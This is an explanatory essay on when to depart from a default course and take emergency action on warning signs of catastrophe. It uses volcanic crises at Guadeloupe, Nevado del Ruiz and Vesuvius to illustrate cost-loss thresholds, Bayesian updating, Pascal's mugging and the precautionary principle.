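# When to Leave the Default Course and Act on Warning Signs of Catastrophe

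## What is the choice between staying the course and emergency action?

People and institutions usually follow a default policy, which is what they do when nothing unusual seems to be happening. Families stay in their town, and airlines fly their schedules. When signs appear that a catastrophe may be near, someone has to choose between continuing the default policy and taking emergency action. Emergency action is an expensive or disruptive departure from the default policy to avoid or reduce the catastrophe, such as evacuating a city or grounding a fleet of aircraft. This choice comes up with volcanoes, storms, epidemics, nuclear alerts and faulty machines, and research on it is spread across decision theory, statistics, psychology and disaster studies.

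Two volcanic crises, nine years apart, ended in opposite ways and show what makes the choice hard.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a dated record of the crisis at La Soufrière, a volcano in the south of Guadeloupe, a French territory in the Caribbean. Earthquakes under the volcano grew more frequent from July 1975, and by the spring of 1976 there were more than 40 times the usual fifteen a month. On 8 July 1976 a steam explosion blocked out the daylight for twenty minutes, and about 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. Two days later the prefect, the French state's chief official on the island, asked them to return to normal life. Nearly all were back by 22 July.

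The experts disagreed. Haroun Tazieff, who headed the volcano observatories of the Paris geophysical institute, announced in mid-July that the population faced no risk (Beauducel, 2008), and then left the island. On 10 August, Tomblin, a colleague from Trinidad, put the probability that magma was present at 0.25, and the probability of a large eruption if it was present at 0.5. If a large eruption needs magma, the overall probability of one was then one in eight. On 12 and 13 August, scientists reported that 40 per cent of an ash sample was fresh volcanic glass, which would mean new magma close to the surface.

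On 15 August three of the scientists told officials that the process was irreversible and that people had to leave the risk area. The prefect ordered 73,600 people out within a day. About 33,600 of them had already left since 12 August, and about 2,000 refused to go. The next day the prefect put the probability that nothing would happen at 1 in 10,000.

The memory of Mount Pelée, on the nearby island of Martinique, also counted. Its 1902 eruption killed 30,000 people, and TIME's *Under the Volcano* opened its report on the Guadeloupe evacuation with that disaster. Many of the scientists assumed that the worst of any explosions would come at or near the start of an eruption, as in 1902, so nobody could wait for one to begin. The regional history gave this fear some support. *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, 1983) cites a count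 of 16 eruptions at comparable volcanoes of the Lesser Antilles. Flows of hot ash and gas followed at some point after the onset in five of them, and within two days in at least two.

La Soufrière did not have a large eruption. It produced 26 steam explosions up to March 1977, and nobody died. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) reports that the inhabitants stayed away for four to six months. The evacuation cost about 342 million dollars at 1976 exchange rates, excluding uninsured belongings and livestock. Feuillard and colleagues explain that observatory staff had looked at the samples hastily and mistaken lumps of clay for glass.

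### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in the Colombian Andes. On 13 November 1985, a fairly small eruption melted part of the ice and sent lahars (flows of volcanic mud and debris) down the river valleys. One destroyed the town of Armero. The US National Research Council's *The Eruption of Nevado Del Ruiz Volcano Colombia, South America* (1991) gives estimates of 20,000 to 24,000 dead at Armero and up to 1,800 more near Chinchiná, on the other side of the mountain. The US Geological Survey puts the deaths at Armero at 23,000.

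Officials had received several warnings before that night. In August instruments on the mountain recorded 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. INGEOMINAS, the Colombian geological institute, pointed out that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about 25 per cent of the time, according to the National Academies volume. A minor eruption on 11 September caught the government's attention. Scientific American's *November 13, 1985* reports that the authorities also knew Armero stood on the deposits of an 1845 lahar and that the same thing could happen again.

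Some evidence also favoured staying the course. Geologists climbed to the summit on 12 November, the day before the disaster, and saw no clear sign of an imminent explosion. On the evening of the disaster, ash fell on Armero and then seemed to stop, and most people went to bed. The official warning never reached them. The National Research Council study team concluded that many people outside the town had understood the danger and worked hard to prepare for it, but the town's officials never recognised it.

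The probabilities given to officials in the two crises were of the same order. Tomblin's figures come to one in eight, and the Colombian figure, taken at face value, is one in four. The comparison is rough because the glass report had raised the estimates for Guadeloupe before the prefect acted, and the Colombian figure was a worldwide average with no date attached. Still, the numbers officials had were no reason to evacuate Guadeloupe but not Armero.

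### Four outcomes

A decision to act or to carry on can meet a catastrophe or the absence of one, so there are four possible results.

| | The catastrophe comes | No catastrophe comes |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergency action** | Justified alarm (Ruiz, 1989) | False alarm (Guadeloupe, August 1976) |
| **Default policy continues** | Miss (Ruiz, 1985) | Justified calm (the 2,000 who stayed on Guadeloupe) |

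A false alarm is an emergency action, or a call for one, that is not followed by a catastrophe. A miss is a catastrophe that happens while the default policy is still in force. In the top row of the table, "catastrophe" means the dangerous event itself, whether or not anyone is still there to be harmed. This matters for the 1989 entry. Four years after Armero, the Colombian geological service told people near Ruiz that an eruption was imminent and that they had to leave. The volcano erupted and nobody died, as Flórez and Garzón recount. We can only guess how many would have died without the warning, as with every alarm that works. Volcano alarms are at least easy to judge, because an eruption happens whether or not people have left. If emergency action stops the event itself, as it may with an epidemic, a justified alarm can look exactly like a false one afterwards.

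The word "justified" in two of the cells refers only to how things turned out, not to whether whoever decided had good reasons. The 2,000 people who refused to leave their homes below La Soufrière survived without paying for lodging or losing work. Some may have weighed the evidence and others may have been stubborn, but they all belong in the same cell of the table.

### Why the outcome does not settle whether the decision was good

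The decision-maker chooses the row of the table, but the column depends on the volcano. Suppose the true chance of a large eruption is one in eight, and the stakes make evacuation the right choice at those odds. Then seven out of eight correct evacuations will be false alarms, and a prefect who wrongly decides not to evacuate at the same odds will look wise seven times out of eight.

People still tend to judge a decision by its outcome. Woo (2018), in *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, calls this outcome bias, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and notes that nobody reviews the decision when losses are small. His example is Montserrat, another Caribbean island, where volcanic unrest in the 1890s, the 1930s and the 1960s died down each time without an eruption. Islanders came to think of the volcano as dormant, but it erupted in 1995. Woo supposes that each earlier episode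 had a one-in-five chance of ending in an eruption, a figure chosen to be modest and not based on measurement. The chance that all three would pass quietly is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so a century without an eruption was about as likely as not.

To judge a decision fairly, we have to consider what the decision-maker could know at the time. Hincks and colleagues tried to do this for Guadeloupe. In 2007 seven volcanologists estimated how probable each kind of observation would be in each possible state of the volcano. The researchers used these estimates to build a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links causes to observations and gives each link a probability. They then entered the observations of 1975–77, including the mistaken report of glass. From 9 July 1976 the median probability of a magmatic eruption within three months was about 0.3, and it was slightly lower on 13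 August, two days before the evacuation order. For 31 August, near the peak, the mean estimate was about 0.4 for a magmatic eruption and 0.5 for no eruption of any kind. Hincks and colleagues call the evacuation "rational and defensible".

That verdict deserves some caution. The group was small and knew the outcome, and one of the researchers had worked on the island during the crisis. They concede that some of their probabilities may be too high. Yet the conclusion would hold even with much lower probabilities, since Tomblin's estimate of one in eight, written down five days before the order, was already a serious chance of a disaster on the scale of 1902. An international committee that met in November 1976 also approved the August evacuation, while advising people to go home. Komorowski and colleagues report that some people on the island still regard the evacuation as unnecessary, and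 twenty years later *Eruption Roulette*, a Los Angeles Times article about dire warnings that had not come true, mentioned it. A better complaint would be that much of the alarm rested on one hurried examination of the ash for fresh glass. An American laboratory's finding that the July ash held none arrived only on 19 September, five weeks after the order.

At Ruiz, too, the outcome does not by itself prove a bad decision, even though 23,000 people died. Evacuating Armero in August would have meant keeping a whole town away for three months on a one-in-four chance, with no date to offer. *Chronology of the principal scientific and governmental actions* (1990), a day-by-day history of the run-up, describes fumbling that people could recognise only in hindsight. But people could have stayed at home through those months and left once the eruption began, if someone had prepared a route to high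 ground and a reliable way to wake the town. Armero lay 45 kilometres from the volcano, and the lahars moved at about 30 kilometres an hour according to EARTH Magazine's *Nevado del Ruiz eruption triggers deadly lahars*, or at up to 45 according to the National Research Council, so the mud would have taken at least an hour to arrive. Nobody had prepared either, although officials had known of the danger since at least September. Given the information available at the time, that was a failure, and it would have been one even if the volcano had not erupted.

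### Signs, base rates and Bayes' rule

A warning sign is an observation that is more common when a catastrophe is coming than when it is not. It can be rare, and it can appear when no catastrophe is coming. Interpreting a sign requires a base rate, which is how often the catastrophe happens in comparable cases, before considering the present signs. Those comparable cases are called the reference class. For Guadeloupe, one reference class was the 16 eruptions in the Lesser Antilles, which gave a base rate of 5 in 16 for dangerous flows once an eruption had started.

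The strength of a sign is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable the sign is if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

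posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with C for the catastrophe and S for the sign,

P(C | S) / P(not C | S) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(S | C) / P(S | not C)].

The vertical bar means "given". If the prior odds of a catastrophe are 1 to 99 and the sign is ten times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise, the posterior odds are 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent.

P(C | S) and P(S | C) are different probabilities, and the Colombian 25 per cent shows how easily they can be confused. "Such earthquakes accompany large eruptions a quarter of the time" can mean that a quarter of such earthquake swarms go with a large eruption, which is P(C | S), the number an official needs. It can also mean that a quarter of large eruptions come with such swarms, which is P(S | C). An official can't estimate the danger from P(S | C) without also knowing P(S | not C) and a base rate.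 INGEOMINAS probably meant the first, but a mayor could not have told from the sentence.

Bayes' rule also shows how much an outcome should change our trust in the people who predicted it. A single outcome can discredit a forecast of near-certainty, but it is only weak evidence against a moderate one. Tazieff's "no risk" gave a quiet ending on Guadeloupe a probability of 1, and Tomblin's figures gave it 7/8. The likelihood ratio is 8/7, or about 1.14, so the quiet ending is almost no reason to trust Tazieff over Tomblin. The prefect gave a quiet ending a chance of 1 in 10,000, if he meant a large eruption and meant the number literally. In that case, the quiet ending favours Tomblin's figures over his by 8,750 to 1.

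### A town below a volcano

The numbers in real crises are disputed, so an invented case is easier to work through. A town of 20,000 people lies below a volcano. Evacuating it for a month would cost 60 million dollars. An eruption with the residents still there would cost 12 billion dollars, and evacuating in time would prevent that loss. With no signs either way, the base rate of eruption is 1 in 1,000 per month.

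What the town should do depends on three things. The first is the probability of an eruption, given the base rate and any signs that have appeared. The second is how much the town would lose by leaving and how much it would lose by being caught in place. Together these losses set the action threshold, the probability of an eruption above which emergency action has the lower expected loss. The third is how much time is left before the eruption compared with the lead time, the time emergency action needs to work. The town can consider waiting for another observation only if it has time to spare. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after that observation instead of before it.

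## How likely must a catastrophe be before emergency action is justified?

For large disasters, the action threshold can be one per cent or less. The town below the volcano shows how to find the figure.

### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability of an eruption in the coming month, C the cost of evacuating for that month, and L the loss that evacuation would avoid. If the town evacuates, it pays C whether or not the volcano erupts. If it stays, it loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p × L. Leaving is cheaper on average when

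C < p × L,

and dividing both sides by L gives

p > C / L.

The ratio C / L is the action threshold. For the town, it is 60 million dollars divided by 12 billion, or 0.5 per cent. At the base rate of 1 in 1,000, staying has an expected loss of 12 million dollars a month and leaving costs 60 million, so the town should stay. If the probability rises to 1 per cent, the expected loss from staying rises to 120 million, so the town should leave even though an eruption is still unlikely.

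Meteorologists have long used this rule. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, cites versions of it from 1952 and 1977, and notes that the ratio is enough to describe a forecast user's decision. Two people can therefore be right to respond differently to the same forecast. A gardener who can cover her seedlings in five minutes should act on a small chance of frost, while a grower whose only protection costs nearly as much as the crop should wait until frost is almost certain.

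*Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that the rule requires perfectly calibrated forecasts, meaning that the event follows on 10 per cent of the occasions when forecasters say 10 per cent. The paper uses C / L only to measure how much its forecasts might be worth to different users, not as its own operating threshold. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days, but volcanologists have few eruptions to check against. An official who compares an expert's 1 per cent with a threshold of 0.5 per cent is therefore also trusting that the expert's 1 per cent is not really 0.2 per cent.

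The rule also minimises the average cost, which suits someone who faces many similar decisions better than it suits a town that can be destroyed only once. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that a society should count N deaths in one event as at least N times as bad as a single death. People sensibly buy insurance for the same reason, although the average customer pays in more than he gets back. If losing the whole town at once counts as twice its dollar value, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent.

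### When the action only partly works

Few evacuations save everyone. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the threshold for an action that reduces the loss without removing it. L is now the whole loss if the event comes and nobody has acted. M is the total loss if the event comes after action, including the cost of acting. The expected cost of acting is then p × M + (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of not acting is p × L. Acting is better when

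p × L > p × M + (1 − p) × C,

which rearranges to

p > C / (L + C − M).

Suppose a fifth of the loss would still occur because some people refuse to leave the town and others leave too late. M is then 2.4 billion dollars plus the 60 million for the evacuation, and the threshold becomes 60 million divided by 9.6 billion, or 0.625 per cent. If the evacuation saves only half of what is at stake, the threshold is 1 per cent, and if it saves a tenth, 5 per cent. A less effective action needs a more probable catastrophe to justify it. The shorter formula gives the same results as long as L stands for the loss that the action avoids, which excludes buildings that an eruption would bury whether or not people evacuated.

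### Thresholds for real volcanoes

*Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2007) proposed combining eruption forecasts with cost-benefit analysis. *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions* (Woo, 2008) expressed the threshold for evacuating in terms of the share of evacuees whose lives the evacuation would save. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) gives the fullest calculation, for two volcanoes near Naples.

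Suppose officials are thinking of moving N people. Each loses R on average by leaving, so C = N × R. If the eruption comes, a share E of them will owe their lives to the evacuation. If the state is willing to pay V to save one life, the loss avoided is L = E × N × V. The number of people cancels out, and

C / L = (R / V) / E.

Marzocchi and Woo put R at about 8,000 euros for three months away from home, based on Italian output per head. They derived V from the authorities' offer of 30,000 euros to each family that moved permanently out of the red zone around Vesuvius, where the emergency plan calls for evacuation. The offer came to about 8,600 euros a person. A resident had roughly a 1 in 100 chance of dying in an eruption, given three large eruptions in 2,000 years, forty years of remaining life and a 15 per cent chance of being in the path of the hot flows. The state was therefore offering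 about 860,000 euros per life saved. Marzocchi and Woo rounded this down to 800,000, so R / V is 0.01.

A pyroclastic flow, a fast avalanche of hot ash and gas, would cover 10 to 20 per cent of the area around Vesuvius. Some residents would not get out in time, so the evacuation would save the lives of about 10 per cent. Dividing 0.01 by 0.1 gives a threshold of 10 per cent. This threshold is a maximum because 800,000 euros is a minimum value for a life.

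Only a rare, very large eruption would threaten the yellow zone, which lies further out. Even if scientists were certain that Vesuvius was about to have a major eruption, Marzocchi and Woo put the chance that it would be large enough to reach this zone at only about one in ten. Evacuating the zone could be worth the cost only if it would save the lives of more than a tenth of the people there, which they think is unlikely.

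Campi Flegrei, the other volcano, is a caldera, a broad volcanic depression where a vent could open in many places. There they divided the map into one-kilometre squares and considered the probability that a pyroclastic flow would reach each square. A flow would kill nearly everyone in any square it reached, so E is about 1 and the threshold is 1 per cent.

Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, stands on a field of small volcanoes where the site of the next eruption is also unknown. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (Wild, Bebbington and colleagues, 2023) compares four break-even probabilities of death for Auckland, one for each combination of two evacuation lengths and two values of a life. By the same reasoning as at Vesuvius, a longer evacuation raises the threshold because each person loses more by leaving, and a higher value of life lowers it.

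| Place | Time away | Event whose probability counts | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented town | one month | an eruption | 0.5% |
| Vesuvius, red zone | three months | an eruption with a pyroclastic flow | 10% |
| Campi Flegrei | three months | a flow reaching one's own square kilometre | 1% |

The 10 per cent threshold at Vesuvius is the probability of an eruption that nine residents in ten would survive or could not escape anyway. Each resident's chance of being saved by leaving is therefore 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. This is the same as the threshold at Campi Flegrei, though the Vesuvius standard seems much more lenient than the others. An official who is given a probability by a volcanologist has to ask what event it refers to.

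These figures are uncertain, and Marzocchi and Woo expect the civil protection authorities to revise many of theirs. Their threshold for Campi Flegrei also compares the cost of a three-month evacuation with the probability of a pyroclastic flow in one month. If the danger stayed constant for the three months, the monthly threshold should be about a third of 1 per cent. Wild and colleagues tested their method on an invented sequence of volcanic unrest and consider it unready for a real crisis. Still, even if the thresholds were wrong by a factor of three, they would be far below the certainty that many scientists want before they speak up. In exercises near Naples and Auckland, Marzocchi and Woo observed that some volcanologists tended not to call for evacuation until the probability was reasonably high. A scientist who fears being wrong in public can think a 5 per cent chance of a pyroclastic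 flow is too low to justify the call, even when people living in its path would find that risk intolerable.

The rule also applies to the 1976 evacuation in Guadeloupe, which cost 342 million dollars. With Tomblin's estimate of a one in eight chance of a large eruption, the evacuation was worth the cost if it would have avoided more than 2.7 billion dollars in losses from such an eruption. Spread over the 73,600 evacuees, that is about 37,000 dollars per life if all of them would have died, or 370,000 if a tenth would have. In August the prefect could not have known the final cost, but his decision to evacuate didn't require the near-certainty he claimed.

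### A large rise in a small probability

The probability of an earthquake can rise several times over and still fall short of the threshold for emergency action. An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people at L'Aquila in central Italy on 6 April 2009, after three months of smaller shocks. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, put the ordinary probability of such an earthquake there at 0.002 per cent a day. Allowing for the increased number of tremors raised their estimate fivefold just before the disaster, to 0.01 per cent a day, or one in 10,000. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, had studied the same earthquake and concluded that evacuation is rarely worth its cost. They recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the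 poorest soil, where evacuation would save more lives for each person moved.

Gulia and colleagues then included a second change, an increase in larger tremors relative to small ones, which also occurs in laboratory rock samples before they break. This raised the peak daily probability to about 0.45 per cent, which was 45 times the earlier estimate for the same city and tremors and passed their threshold for a short evacuation. But the researchers knew which earthquake they were trying to explain, and one success in retrospect is little evidence of how often the method would raise false alarms elsewhere. Even when an official can calculate C / L precisely, the decision still depends on someone's estimate of p.

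### Why most alarms should be false

The break-even threshold for evacuation at Campi Flegrei is a probability of 1 per cent. If officials evacuate one square there 100 times, each time when the probability that a pyroclastic flow will reach it is 1 per cent, they should expect one deadly flow and 99 false alarms. Together, the 100 evacuations cost as much as the one loss they avoid. If officials evacuate at 2 per cent instead, they should expect 49 false alarms in every 50 evacuations, but the loss avoided will be twice the cost of those 50 evacuations.

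As with the quiet decades on Montserrat, a long run of false alarms proves little. If each evacuation has a one in 100 chance of being necessary, the probability that fifty in a row will all be unnecessary is about 0.6. The threshold calculation assumes that each false alarm costs the same as the last. If people lose trust and stop responding, C rises and E falls, and both changes raise the threshold.

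The body's defences often work the same way. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, explains why evolution would produce anxiety, pain, vomiting and cough that often seem excessive. Suppose someone hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and failing to run from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Running is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability of a lion is above 1 per cent. For noises right at that threshold, 99 flights in 100 will be false alarms, even in a healthy animal, though an animal that also runs from louder and more lion-like noises will be right more often. In Nesse's account, panic attacks are emergency responses of this kind with no danger present.

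The principle also helps doctors decide when to suppress such a response. Blocking a cough or a fever is often safe because many episodes are stronger than the situation requires. But it is occasionally disastrous, as when a patient whose cough has been suppressed after surgery develops pneumonia. Nesse limits the argument to responses that do much less harm than they prevent. He adds that better information reduces false alarms without reducing safety, because it makes it possible to tell a lion's noises from others.

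### When the emergency action is itself a catastrophe

When the emergency action is a nuclear strike, acting on a false alarm can be worse than failing to act on a real one. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its missiles as soon as its instruments indicate an incoming attack. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged one such warning to be a false alarm.

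The formula for partly effective action shows why this case differs from a lion or a volcano. Suppose that holding fire during a real attack would mean a loss of 100 units. Launching would not stop the warheads already on their way, though it might save some of the country's own missiles from destruction, so let M be 90. Launching at a false alarm would start a nuclear war that nobody had begun, so let C be 100 as well. These numbers are invented, but they give

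100 / (100 + 100 − 90) = 0.91.

The leaders would have to be more than 91 per cent sure of the attack. If launching did not reduce the loss at all, the threshold would be 100 per cent, and no warning could justify launching.

Supporters of launch on warning answer that an enemy who expects immediate retaliation is less likely to attack. That is a reason to have the policy, or to appear to have it, but it doesn't help whoever must decide whether to launch, because by then either deterrence has failed or the warning is false. The policy might also start a war over a false alarm, and its supporters have to weigh that risk against the attacks it deters.

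Irreversible action, even when it is less terrible than war, also removes the chance to use better information later. Evacuees can go home if a warning proves false, but a launched missile can't be called back. C should include the value of that lost chance.

### Losses without a clear upper limit

All these calculations depend on a figure for L. If L has no upper limit, C / L can be arbitrarily close to zero, and any catastrophe with a probability above zero seems to require emergency action, almost regardless of C.

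In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that this problem can arise from ordinary statistics, a result he called the dismal theorem. Let c be future consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy, with present consumption set to 1. The poorer people are, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them. A common assumption makes its worth proportional to c^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. If y is the natural logarithm of c, the extra unit's worth is proportional to e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls.

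If y followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known spread, very low values would become improbable faster than the extra unit became valuable. The expected worth would be finite. In practice nobody knows the spread, and economists have to infer it from a limited number of observations, n. Allowing for every spread that it might have turns the bell curve into a distribution with fat tails, in which extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. The probability of very low y now shrinks only like |y|^(−(n+k)), where k stands for knowledge from before the observations. The product

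e^(η|y|) × |y|^(−(n+k))

grows without limit as y falls, however large n is. More data postpone the explosion without preventing it. On this reckoning people should give up almost anything today for one more certain unit of future consumption.

One can object that consumption has a floor and that no loss is really infinite. Weitzman agreed and put in a floor himself. He tied it to a number λ, which expresses how much consumption a society would give up to reduce the probability of its own end. For one person, studies of the value of a life suggest a λ of roughly 100. For civilisation it is presumably far larger, but nobody knows how much. If η is 2 and the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is p, his equations imply that it is worth giving up a share

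pλ / (1 + pλ)

of all consumption to remove the danger. At a probability of 0.5 per cent and a λ of 1,000 this is 83 per cent, which Weitzman gives as an example. The same formula gives 33 per cent when λ is 100 and 98 per cent when it is 10,000. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer now depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure.

Weitzman thought climate change was the clearest case. His rough guess was a 5 per cent chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of warming above 20°C, and he called these figures unbelievably crude. He also wondered whether taking the theorem literally would "freeze all progress", and whether proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering have fat tails of their own. Massive spending on new energy technology might also prove an irreversible mistake, as might letting greenhouse gases accumulate. He advised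 judging case by case how much prior knowledge limits the damage. Nordhaus (2010), another economist, argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on aversion to risk. That seems right for volcanoes, for example, which can kill only the people within their reach, so the theorem gives no reason to abandon the thresholds for Vesuvius or Campi Flegrei. But where nothing known limits the harm, we still have no number for L, even if Nordhaus is right.

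### Tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

The thought experiment Pascal's mugging is an extreme case of this problem. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a far larger sum tomorrow. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, so the stranger raises the sum until even a tiny chance that he is honest gives the exchange a positive expected value. If the sum can grow faster than the chance of honesty shrinks, anyone who strictly follows expected value has to hand over the wallet. The same reasoning applies to threats, so anyone who can describe a large enough catastrophe could demand emergency action.

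Ignoring every probability below some cut-off would give us a reason to refuse the mugger, but we would also ignore dangers that deserve attention. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines a particle-physics experiment for which other scientists had published an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. The limit was small enough to ignore in most circumstances, but multiplied by the world's population it allowed for a significant number of expected deaths. For example, a one in 100 million chance of killing eight billion people means 80 expected deaths, and nobody would approve an experiment that was sure to kill 80 people. By this standard, an experiment's organisers can call the risk negligible only when the expected number of deaths is well below one.

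A better defence against the mugger is to ask what evidence supports the probability. His promise gives Pascal hardly any more reason to think that handing over the wallet will bring the reward than that keeping it will. If equally speculative stories support both choices, they roughly cancel. The earthquakes under La Soufrière were stronger evidence, because large eruptions had followed similar unrest at other volcanoes and nobody had an equally good reason to think that people would die because they had left. This defence doesn't solve the philosophical problem, since one can always imagine that one story is slightly more likely than the other and that the possible loss is large enough to make that difference matter. Some philosophers therefore limit how much any outcome can count, which brings back the question of where the limit should be. Real decisions about volcanoes seldom raise this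 problem, because a probability of one in eight, or even one in 100, is not tiny.

### The precautionary principle and its critics

When L and p are both poorly known, some people would give up the calculation and follow a precautionary principle. In its mild form, the principle is that a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing protection against serious harm. The cost-loss rule already implies this, since its thresholds are far below certainty. Stronger versions forbid any activity that might cause a catastrophe until someone has shown it to be safe.

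*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) defends a strong version of the principle for cases of ruin. Uncertainty about a model widens the range of possible results and makes the worst ones more probable, so doubt about the science calls for more caution. The paper limits this argument to dangers with fat tails. For a thin-tailed danger, doubt might raise the probability of ruin from 10^(−40) to 10^(−30), which is still too low to worry about. The paper applies the argument to genetically modified crops, arguing that nature's methods have a much longer record and therefore carry less uncertainty.

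Weitzman considered the same crops and came to nearly the opposite view. He thought it implausible that crops with genes chosen for human convenience would outcompete wild plants, because natural selection has already tried countless mutations over millions of years. Both arguments rely on nature's long record, but they differ on whether modified crops fall within it. The precautionary principle cannot settle this because the question is biological.

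The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more general objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that the strong principle, if taken seriously, forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, banning a crop may leave people hungry, and approving it may damage the environment. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Sunstein still accepted a narrower precautionary principle against catastrophes. His objection is strong in the case of La Soufrière, where a rule against causing serious harm would have ruled out both evacuating, which kept tens of thousands of people from their homes and work for months, and staying, which might have killed them.

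The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting where the principle applies. He borrowed from John Rawls the conditions under which it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face alternatives with outcomes that nobody could accept. Gardiner added that only realistic dangers count, which excludes the mugger case. Within these limits the principle no longer forbids everything, because the cautious option has a tolerable worst case. However, deciding which dangers are realistic requires at least a rough judgement of probability, even though the principle is meant for cases where reliable probabilities are missing.

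Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answered Sunstein with a test of consistency. The standard of evidence and harm used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Of the precautions that pass, one should choose the least burdensome. If the standard is a realistic chance of mass death, evacuating a town passes, because leaving brings expense and hardship but does not threaten thousands of lives. Launching nuclear missiles on a warning fails, because the launch also carries a realistic chance of mass death. The test does not help when every option fails it, for instance if the only choices left were a dangerous climate and a dangerous form of geoengineering. Decision-makers would then have to compare the probabilities and losses, even if they knew them poorly.

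## How much should a warning sign change the estimate?

When the chance of an eruption is at its base rate of 1 in 1,000 a month, the people in the town below the volcano should stay where they are. Then an earthquake swarm, a burst of many small shocks, begins under the mountain. In records from this volcano and others like it, swarms occur in 80 per cent of the months before eruptions and in 4 per cent of other months. The likelihood ratio of a swarm is 80 divided by 4, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by 20 gives posterior odds of 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent.

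Out of 100,000 months, 100 come before eruptions, and 80 of those have a swarm. About 4,000 of the other 99,900 months also have one. Only 80 of the roughly 4,080 swarms, or about 2 per cent, lead to an eruption, so anyone who mistakes the 80 per cent for the probability of an eruption overstates the danger by a factor of about forty.

A 2 per cent chance is still four times the action threshold of 0.5 per cent. Staying now has an expected loss of about 235 million dollars and leaving costs 60 million, so the town should evacuate. A weaker sign would also have been enough. To find how strong a sign has to be, divide the odds at the threshold by the prior odds:

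(1 / 199) / (1 / 999) ≈ 5.

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the sign would need a likelihood ratio of about 50, so an error in the base rate distorts the estimate as much as an error by the same factor in the likelihood ratio.

The records of quiet months deserve more attention than they usually get. Even if every eruption followed a swarm, the likelihood ratio would rise only from 20 to 25. If swarms occurred in 16 per cent of quiet months instead of 4, it would fall to 5, and the cases for leaving and staying would be about equally strong. The town can also measure the quiet-month rate itself, because 25 years of records contain 300 quiet months, about twelve of them with swarms. It has only one eruption every 83 years, so the estimate that 80 per cent of eruptions follow a swarm has to come mostly from other volcanoes.

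A month without a swarm lowers the probability of an eruption from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,800, because its likelihood ratio is 20 per cent divided by 96 per cent, or about 0.21.

### Several signs, or one sign several times

Suppose the volcano also starts giving off more sulphurous gas, which happens in 50 per cent of the months before eruptions and 5 per cent of other months. This sign alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two signs are independent, their ratios multiply to 200, and the probability of an eruption rises to about 17 per cent.

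Independence here has a strict meaning. Among months before eruptions, a swarm must not make extra gas any more or less likely, and the same must hold among quiet months. Volcanoes often break the second condition. Hot water moving underground can shake the rock and release gas without any eruption to follow. The correct ratio for the second sign is

P(gas | swarm, eruption) / P(gas | swarm, no eruption).

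If extra gas accompanies 60 per cent of the swarms before eruptions and 50 per cent of the swarms in quiet months, which is compatible with the earlier figures, the gas adds a ratio of only 1.2. The combined ratio is then 24, and the probability of an eruption is about 2.3 per cent. Multiplying the two original ratios as if the signs were independent overstated that probability sevenfold. The same method would understate the probability if gas and swarms almost never coincided in quiet months.

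Reports that repeat a single source are the extreme case of dependence. If three newspapers report the same swarm from the same seismograph, the town has one sign with a ratio of 20. A mayor who counts three signs multiplies 20 × 20 × 20 to get 8,000, and arrives at a probability of 89 per cent. Everyone who passed on the mistaken report of fresh glass on Guadeloupe was likewise repeating the same mistake. When a second report arrives, it is useful to ask how likely it would have been to arrive if the first one were wrong.

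*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of statistical monitoring methods by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), notes that sensors watching a river for contamination tend to give correlated readings, and that people in a social network influence one another. Ten agreeing sensors in the same bend of the river, or ten worried friends who all talk to each other, may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

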